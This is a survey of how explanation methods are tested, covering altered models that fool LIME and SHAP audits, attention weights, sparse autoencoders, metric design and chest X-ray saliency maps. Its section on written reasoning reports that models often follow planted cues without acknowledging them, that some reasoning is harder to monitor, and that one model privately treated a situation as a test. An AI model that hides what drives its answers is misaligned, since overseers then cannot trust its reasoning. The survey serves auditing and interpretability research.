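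### Explaining recorded outputs

Rule of Thumb, a newer method from the same group, produces explanations from real inputs and recorded outputs, without running the model again. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, fit one simple model to all the records:

f(x) ≈ F(G + Σ sⱼ(xⱼ))

Here sⱼ(xⱼ) is the score for feature j, and G is the starting guess when no features are known. For classifiers, F turns the sum into a probability. The software hides a random set of features at each fitting step, so the sum must predict the output from the rest. A feature's score then measures how much knowing its value should change the prediction.

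The researchers tested the method on the same three datasets, again with ten altered models. The table gives the share of records for which each explanation gave the top rank to the feature the model really used.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS | 0% to 0.3% | 1.9% to 35.0% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 89.5% to 91.0% |

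In the remaining 9% to 10.5% of cases on the crime data, Rule of Thumb ranked another feature first, probably because many social and economic features are correlated with a community's racial composition. That feature was never one of the decoys.

SHAP can also resist these alterations if it fills in missing features with realistic values, as in the first table. However, Rawal and colleagues argue that this requires estimating the joint distribution of all the features, which is harder than training the classifier and often impractical.

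Rule of Thumb adds up separate scores, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the output is 1 when two yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature alone predicts the output, so both would get a score of zero, even though together they determine it completely.

Rule of Thumb is also useful when an auditor can collect a system's outputs but can't query it. The news organization The Markup faced this problem when it audited Amazon's product rankings, so it trained a substitute model to imitate them and explained the substitute. Rawal and colleagues trained several substitutes with similar accuracies, from 0.69 to 0.72, and found that SHAP ranked the features differently depending on the substitute. Rule of Thumb gave high scores to whether the product was an Amazon brand and whether Amazon was the seller.

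This is good evidence that explanations of a substitute can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that Rule of Thumb's answer is right, since nobody outside Amazon knows what the system uses. The researchers say their method needs no substitute, but it also fits a model to the recorded outputs, and the choice of that model's form can affect the scores.

### Combining methods

An auditor might combine two explanation methods in the hope that an alteration that misleads one will not mislead the other. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME and SHAP scores. On COMPAS, the only dataset they tested, the combination withstood a wider range of alterations than either method alone, though the most effective alterations gradually made its explanations less accurate too. They didn't test a model altered to mislead the combination itself, which they acknowledge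 makes the comparison unfair. They also didn't check whether the combined scores explain ordinary models well.

Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence, since Anders and colleagues changed the explanations from three gradient-based methods with a single altered model. A more useful check would compare results that rely on different information, such as a SHAP explanation and an AXE score from real records.

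### What an auditor needs besides an explanation

The most direct evidence is the model's outputs for real people, broken down by group. The altered models in the AXE and Rule of Thumb tests used only race or gender to make decisions, so a table of outcomes by group would have exposed them without an explanation method. Unequal outcomes don't show which feature caused them, but a developer can't hide them by changing only the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs.

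An auditor who can run the model can keep the test realistic by changing related features together. In the first example, raising x₂ by 1 and x₃ by 0.4 raises the output of both models by 0.1. Raising only x₂ by 1 raises the original model's output by 0.1 and the altered model's by 4.1. Such a large gap between the effects of realistic and unrealistic changes is a reason to investigate, although it doesn't prove that anyone altered the model on purpose.

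Heo and colleagues point out that an auditor who has neither the original model nor the training data has no original explanation to compare with the suspicious one. With the data and the training code, the auditor could retrain the model and compare the explanations. The auditor would need more than one retrained model, because explanations also vary between training runs when nobody has tampered with the model.

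The law may not provide all of this access. According to Rawal and colleagues in *Rule of Thumb*, Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, but normally doesn't let them run new inputs through the model. They can get the source code only in certain circumstances, such as when other checks have proved insufficient. AXE and Rule of Thumb could work under these limits if the auditor also has the model's outputs for those data. But if the developer supplies the outputs, the auditor needs a way to confirm that they came from the system in use.

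## Testing explanations of language models

Most of the tests so far concern heat maps and scores for columns in a table. Explanations of language models also include attention weights, features found inside the network and reasoning that the model writes out. Researchers test these in similar ways, by looking for a different explanation that fits the same output, randomizing weights or planting a known answer.

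### Attention weights

In the late 2010s, many language models read a text with a recurrent network. It turns each word t into a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. An attention layer then gives each word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the output depends on the weighted average of the hidden states:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a language model's output.

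Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on text classification, question answering and inference tasks. They compared the weights with gradients using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement from −1 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler model that processes each word separately.

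They then shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where the answer depends on a few telltale words.

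A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose θ · hₜ is 2, 1 and 3 for three words. Attention weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give a score of 2. Weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) also give 2, although the first word, which had 80% of the attention before, now gets none.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the other two tests. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

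Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests in "Attention is not not Explanation". In the first, they gave every word the same attention weight. This hardly reduced accuracy on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, because changing weights that the model doesn't need proves little. In the second, they trained eight models with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied widely between seeds, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

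For the third test, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. It minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that were about as accurate as the original models but had very different attention weights. The weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search, but the result still supports part of Jain and Wallace's case.

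The last test used the attention weights as a guide for a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1. SST and IMDb are collections of film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
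| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped another model more than equal weights did, so they were not arbitrary. But this shows that they pick out informative words, not that the original model relied on those words. If a model relied on the wrong words, a faithful explanation of it would be little help to another model.

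Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Jain and Wallace want it to show faithfully what caused the output, and they expect the prediction to change when the attention weights are very different. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation, but they argue that attention can still provide a plausible explanation.

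Later work questioned the adversary test as well. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the second model copy the first one's mistakes severely limits the search for alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering or inference. The evidence from trained adversaries therefore comes mainly from text classification with an older kind of network.

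### Scores for words and passages

Attribution methods such as SHAP can also score the parts of a prompt, but Sarpong and Commey point out that large language models complicate this. Their output is a sequence, so the tester must choose to explain one token (a word or part of a word), the probability of the whole answer or its correctness. The features could be tokens, sentences or entire documents. Computation is another obstacle, because integrated gradients needs many passes through a model that may have a trillion parameters.

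Comparisons on smaller models have found inconsistencies between methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined whether six attribution methods systematically favor certain words or positions, using two text classifiers, one of them based on BERT. It argues that such biases can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. Two methods may therefore disagree about a sentence mainly because of a bias that one of them shows across many sentences.

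*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tested attributions for models that write code by measuring how much importance they assigned to irrelevant material in the prompt. FeatureSHAP, which varies parts of the prompt and records how the output changes, gave this material a median score of zero. Random scoring gave medians of 0.127 to 0.177. A language model that simply estimated the scores did almost as well as FeatureSHAP, with medians of 0.01 to 0.02.

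That last result shows a weakness in the test. A language model can identify an irrelevant passage from the prompt without information about what the code-writing model used, so an explanation that is merely plausible can do well.

### Sparse autoencoders and random models

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a language model's activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers, as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers examine the texts that activate each feature to work out what it represents, such as legal terms or DNA sequences.

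Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the original randomization test to these features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed the unaltered models random noise in place of words.

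The main score, auto-interpretability, measures how well a short description captures a feature. A language model writes the description from example texts, then uses it to judge whether highlighted words activate the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for the smallest models. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activations also didn't clearly separate trained from random models.

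Trained and random models did differ in how widely each feature's activation spreads across tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, as Hedström and colleagues did for the scores in a map. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers as features became less tied to particular words, whereas in random models most features responded to one or a few tokens in every layer.

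This test differs from the one for saliency maps, because the researchers trained a new autoencoder for each random network. The autoencoder may correctly describe structure that was already in the text. Suppose that the input is x = Dz, where z lists many possible features, only a few of them active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the scores, but don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

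Two studies report other measures that separate trained from random models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) used a score based on the geometry of the features' directions. The score stayed near its minimum for autoencoders trained on a copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M with random weights. It was higher for the trained model at all ten layers tested, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the models' activations without an autoencoder. With random weights, its procedure found none of 175 features in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in Mistral 7B.

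### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder that determines which features are active and a decoder that gives each feature a direction. The researchers fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

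| Score | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

Concepts could be detected nearly as well without learned features, because with 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The other two scores did distinguish the fully trained autoencoders from the random ones.

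Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders on all the standard scores. They base this mostly on a third baseline, in which each feature's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. But this limit still allows considerable learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have one of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. The baseline is therefore only partly random, and its success is weaker evidence against the scores than the paper suggests.

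Their test on artificial data is more convincing because the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Reproducing the activations well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

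Features also vary between training runs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders on the same language model with different random seeds and found close matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of features. A feature may describe something real in the model, but another run would probably produce a different set of features.

### Written reasoning and planted cues

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a remark that the user favors answer C. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

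Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the cues that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged these cues ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the rate was 53.9% for cues that appealed to the user's opinion.

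These rates depend on who or what decides whether a text acknowledges a cue. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real.

How often a model reports a cue also depends on the kind of cue, so a high rate for one kind does not imply a high rate for another. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

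Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment when they answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including any mention of the cue.

A low rate of mentioning cues is also less worrying if the model rarely follows them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) therefore measures how often a model follows a cue without stating in its reasoning that it has decided to do so:

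unverbalized adoption = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If a model follows 50% of cues and its reasoning states this in 90% of those cases, its rate of unverbalized adoption is 5%. If a second model follows only 5% of cues and its reasoning states this in 20% of those cases, its rate is 4%. The second model therefore has slightly less unstated influence overall, even though its reasoning looks far less faithful. The study also runs each question without a cue, which helps to exclude cases where the model would have given that answer anyway.

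Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is accurate or that it produced the answer. Researchers can test whether the reasoning produced the answer by changing the reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) scores the words in the prompt twice, once for their effect on the answer and once for their effect on the written explanation. If the two sets of scores differ, the answer and the explanation may have come from different parts of the prompt. The scores come from a variant of LIME, so the comparison is only as reliable as that method.

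Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating activations into text

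One response is to read the activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented the situation as a test without saying so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

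These checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. The two copies train together, so they could in principle settle on wording that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues showed a similar gap, since reconstruction was good but few of the true features were found. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that automated auditors given this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

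Lindsey argues that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations directly.

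## How evaluations are designed and how design choices change the result

Every ranking of explanation methods depends on choices researchers make before scoring the methods, such as which model, images and metric to use. Researchers usually can't show that a choice is correct, because they have no true explanation to check the results against.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,459 papers in *Unifying VXAI* and found 362 that proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics, more than 400 in all, into 41 groups. Metrics in the largest group (119 papers) compare explanations with a planted or human-marked answer. Those in the next largest (75 papers) alter features in the order the explanation gives, as the deletion test does. Eight groups contain only one paper each. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good explanation, so most scores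 are meaningful only in comparison with another score.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues found contradictory verdicts on some methods, including Grad-CAM, across 18 earlier comparisons. Their benchmark, LATEC, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on 2D images, 3D medical volumes and point clouds (3D shapes stored as sets of points). They released about 326,000 saliency maps and 378,000 scores.

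They also checked how often metrics for the same property ranked a method more similarly than chance would. On 2D images, this happened in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for stability. Guided backpropagation ranked first of 17 methods on two faithfulness metrics and last on a third. The metrics agreed most often on KernelSHAP, mainly by ranking it low, and its average faithfulness rank was 14.3.

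### Purpose, data and methods

A team choosing an explanation method for a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays first has to decide what the method's maps should show. They could show regions that are enough for the network to answer "pneumonia", which the insertion test measures, or regions that the answer depends on, which the deletion test measures.

Different maps can suit the two purposes. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared insertion and deletion scores image by image and found correlations between −0.64 and −0.72 for all eight of their methods, so a map that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. The classifier's confidence may explain part of this, because an image with a high starting score tends to have a large area under both curves, which counts as good for insertion but bad for deletion.

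The team might then look for published results, but these may not carry over to another type of data. In LATEC, LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of the 17 methods on flat images and the best of 14 on point clouds. Within one type of data, rankings were mostly consistent across datasets and networks, so results from similar images are a better guide.

Results can also depend on an explanation method's settings, and even on how software processes the map at the end. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from two methods and scored them again, without changing the network or the underlying attributions. On ROAD, a version of the deletion test, SmoothGrad rose from last of eight to third. On the ordinary deletion test, integrated gradients fell from first to a tie for fifth.

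### Settings of the metric

Anyone running a deletion test must decide how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with and whether to rescale the attribution scores first. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched 18 combinations of common options to find which most favored each of three explanation methods. The table gives their results for 500 small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

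| Settings | Gradient | LRP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical choices from the literature | 23.28 | **21.31** | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favor the gradient | **19.61** | 25.86 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favor LRP | 47.42 | **43.53** | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favor KernelSHAP | 19.95 | 26.42 | **19.55** |

Any of the three methods can rank first, although KernelSHAP's lead is only 2% and the researchers give no margin of error. On handwritten digits, replacing pixels with a blur instead of random noise moved LRP from last to first. On ImageNet photographs, however, the gradient scored best in every comparison that Wickstrøm and colleagues published.

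Vandersmissen and Oramas, by contrast, concluded that settings have little effect on rankings. They found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between versions of the insertion test and between versions of the deletion test. The two findings may be compatible, because a correlation across images can be high even when the ranking of the methods changes. Suppose method A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three images with one setting and 2, 3 and 4 with another, while method B scores 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 with both. Each method's scores correlate perfectly across the two settings, but B scores higher with the first and A with the second.

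Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks:

r = (1/|A|) · Σₐ Rₐ / M

Here A is the set of settings, M is the number of methods, and Rₐ is a method's rank under setting a, from 0 for the best to M − 1 for the worst. With three methods and three settings, a method that ranks first twice and last once scores (0 + 0 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.22. Averaging across settings leaves much less room to pick a favorable one, though someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

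The idea is sound, but the published averages are hard to reconcile with the other results. The averages rank the gradient last on ImageNet, where it had performed best in every published comparison.

### Comparison baselines, images and seeds

Evaluators also need to know how well a meaningless map would score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) compared four explanation methods with an edge detector, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. One test replaced pixels with the average color, starting with the lowest-ranked, so a good map should leave the class score almost unchanged. The edge detector got the best result, even though it doesn't use the network at all. It ranks large areas of even color low, and replacing those areas removes little information.

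Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, also did well on this test. Without the edge detector for comparison, that result would have looked like evidence of faithfulness. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the order of the methods reversed. Gradient times input then ranked first if they replaced the removed pixels with the average color, and SHAP ranked first if they used random colors.

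An average over many images can hide how much the ranking varies between them. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the metric ranks the methods identically on every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector, which consistently ranked near the bottom on that metric, it fell to 0.37. With 10,000 images, the average scores were precise, but the method with the best average could easily do worse than another on a given image. These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general verdict on the metrics.

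Random seeds also add variation, both in sampling-based methods such as KernelSHAP and in retrained networks. Researchers who test only one network with one seed can't tell whether a difference between methods is real or due to the seed.

### The decision rule

Finally, the team has to use many scores to choose one method. The most consistent method in LATEC was Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. On 2D images, it has the best average rank if only faithfulness and stability count, with equal weight. If complexity is added with the same weight, Expected Gradients drops to tenth of 17 methods, because it came last on all three complexity metrics, which give better scores to maps that concentrate on a few pixels.

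Expected Gradients' lead on stability also depends on how the metrics are counted. It came first on three of the six stability metrics, but only sixth, seventh and ninth on the others. The three it won are versions of the relative stability measure, and none of the 17 methods' ranks differed by more than one place across them. Averaging the six metrics therefore counts nearly the same result three times. Because scores near zero can dominate these three metrics, they may also favor a method that spreads its scores widely. GradientSHAP's pixel rankings were among the least stable in the rotation, lighting and compression tests on ImageNet.

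Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary between metrics. Their benchmark only compares methods with each other, so a method can rank high without being faithful enough to use.

### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

People who use explanations face a similar problem when two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, so they looked instead at the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

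Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision gives scores of 5 for income, −4 for debt, 2 for age and 1 for savings. A second gives −6 for income, −2 for debt, 3 for age and 1 for savings. Each feature's rank depends on the size of its score, ignoring the sign, and the first four measures use only the top three features in each explanation.

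| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both explanations share | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same position and sign | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.80 |
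| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

Two explanations can agree completely by one measure and not at all by another. The measures also have different chance levels. For the COMPAS records, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement, the fraction of features the lists share, can't fall below 0.6 and averages 0.71 by chance. Rank agreement, which counts only shared features that have the same rank in both lists, averages 0.14 by chance.

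On COMPAS, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, as expected, since only the second pair multiplies by the input. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when they scored pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the features matters, but the methods also differed, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

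They then showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which one they would rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. KernelSHAP was among the worst methods on 2D images in LATEC, although that doesn't show it was the wrong choice for a table with seven features.

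*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can control, and trains the model so that the methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement between those methods would then no longer be independent evidence that either is right.

When two explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest finding the source of the disagreement first. The user should check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, then compare their baselines and how they define an absent feature. The user should then rerun each method with more samples to estimate its error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

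### Testing the metrics

Researchers can't check directly whether a faithfulness metric measures faithfulness, because that too would require knowing the correct explanation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, therefore test whether a metric behaves consistently. They disturb only the input or the model, since they can see from the predictions how severe the disturbance was. Their method, MetaQuantus, has two requirements:

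- **Noise resilience.** If a small disturbance leaves the prediction unchanged, the metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay about the same.
- **Reactivity.** If a severe disturbance breaks the link between the model and its explanation, the scores should change clearly.

A metric's scores should stay stable under harmless disturbances and change under severe ones. A metric that gives every explanation a score of 0.7 is perfectly resilient to noise but can't detect a broken explanation. If a metric returns random numbers, its scores change after a severe disturbance, but also after a harmless one. The later study of repaired randomization tests used this approach to score the tests' reliability.

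A metric can meet both requirements and still be invalid. For example, the file size of a saliency map might stay stable under faint noise and change when the model breaks, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. LATEC's three complexity metrics are a more realistic example. They agreed better than chance on every method, yet Klein and colleagues doubt that they measure what people mean by a simple map. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region.

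### A short protocol

Sarpong and Commey's checklist, published in July 2026, asks researchers to report ten things:

- **The question:** the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed, and the baseline.
- **The method:** what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the number of samples, seeds and estimated error.
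- **The evidence:** a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses that apply.

They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and recommend Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, for computing the scores. Shared software makes results easier to reproduce, but users still have to choose the settings. The checklist also doesn't explicitly ask for a meaningless explanation as a comparison or for a decision rule. With those additions, the evidence supports the following procedure:

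1. Before computing any scores, write down what the explanation is for, which properties matter and what result would lead to choosing or rejecting a method.
2. Use the model and type of data that the explanation will serve in practice. Record each method's settings, including any blurring or rescaling of its maps.
3. Run a sanity check and reject methods that don't respond to what the task requires.
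4. Choose several metrics that work in different ways, and check that each holds steady under harmless changes and reacts to severe ones. Count near-duplicates as one.
5. Score random maps and, for images, an edge detector alongside the real methods.
6. Repeat the comparison across reasonable metric settings, random seeds and retrained models, and report how rankings vary between images as well as on average.
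7. If the winner changes with choices that the intended use doesn't settle, report a tie.

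## How saliency maps perform on medical images

Radiology researchers often use saliency maps to show where a classifier found a disease. To do this, a map has to highlight the abnormality a radiologist would mark, and it should keep doing so when a hospital retrains the network or replaces a scanner. Two studies of chest X-rays provide baseline results, and later work has tested the maps at other hospitals, on damaged images and on 3D scans.

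### Four tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public datasets. One has 10,675 X-rays, with an outline of each pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The other has 14,863 X-rays, with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The main classifier was InceptionV3, and the tests asked four questions:

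- Do the map's high scores fall inside the abnormality?
- Does the map change when the network's weights become random?
- Do two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 give similar maps (repeatability)?
- Do InceptionV3 and a different network, DenseNet121, give similar maps (reproducibility)?

The researchers scored localization by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the abnormality, and recall is the share of the abnormality that the map highlights. The curve plots both at every brightness cutoff, and a perfect map scores 1. To pass, a method had to beat an "average mask", the average of the outlines or boxes from all the training and validation images. For repeatability and reproducibility, the pass mark was an average SSIM of 0.5.

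Each cell of the table gives the verdict for pneumothorax first, then pneumonia. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using integrated gradients.

| Method | Localization | Randomization | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail / Fail | Fail / Pass | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail / Fail | Fail / Pass | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail |
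| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail / Fail | Fail / Pass | Fail / Fail | Fail / Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Fail / Fail | Pass / Pass | Fail / Pass | Fail / Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail / Fail | Pass / Pass | Fail / Pass | Fail / Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail / Fail | Pass / Pass | Pass / Pass | Fail / Pass |
| XRAI | Pass / Pass | Fail / Fail | Pass / Pass | Fail / Pass |

No method passed all four tests on either dataset. The localization scores also show how low the bar was:

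| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

On pneumonia, the average mask, which is the same for every patient, did better than every saliency method except XRAI. With SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, a random network's maps matched the pneumonia bounding boxes better than the trained network's maps did.

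Some of the randomization test results are too close to the pass limit to rely on. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its maps at least as much as maps differ between two patients. The table gives the SSIM after randomization, followed by the limit it had to fall below.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (limit 0.239) | 0.173 (limit 0.200) |
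| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (limit 0.435) | 0.369 (limit 0.542) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (limit 0.359) | 0.234 (limit 0.299) |
| XRAI | 0.814 (limit 0.631) | 0.723 (limit 0.646) |

On pneumothorax, the gradient failed by 0.011, and Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed by 0.005 or less. These margins are much smaller than the scores' standard deviations, which range from about 0.05 to 0.11. Guided backpropagation stayed above the limit until the researchers randomized the bottom layer, which fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that its maps depend mainly on the early filters.

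XRAI clearly failed the randomization test, but it was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. Both results may be due to XRAI taking its regions from the image, which keeps part of the map's structure the same whichever network is being explained.

Arun and colleagues recommend locating abnormalities with a network trained for that task. Such a network outlines them better than a saliency map does, but it doesn't explain how a separate classifier reached its diagnosis.

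### Comparison with radiologists

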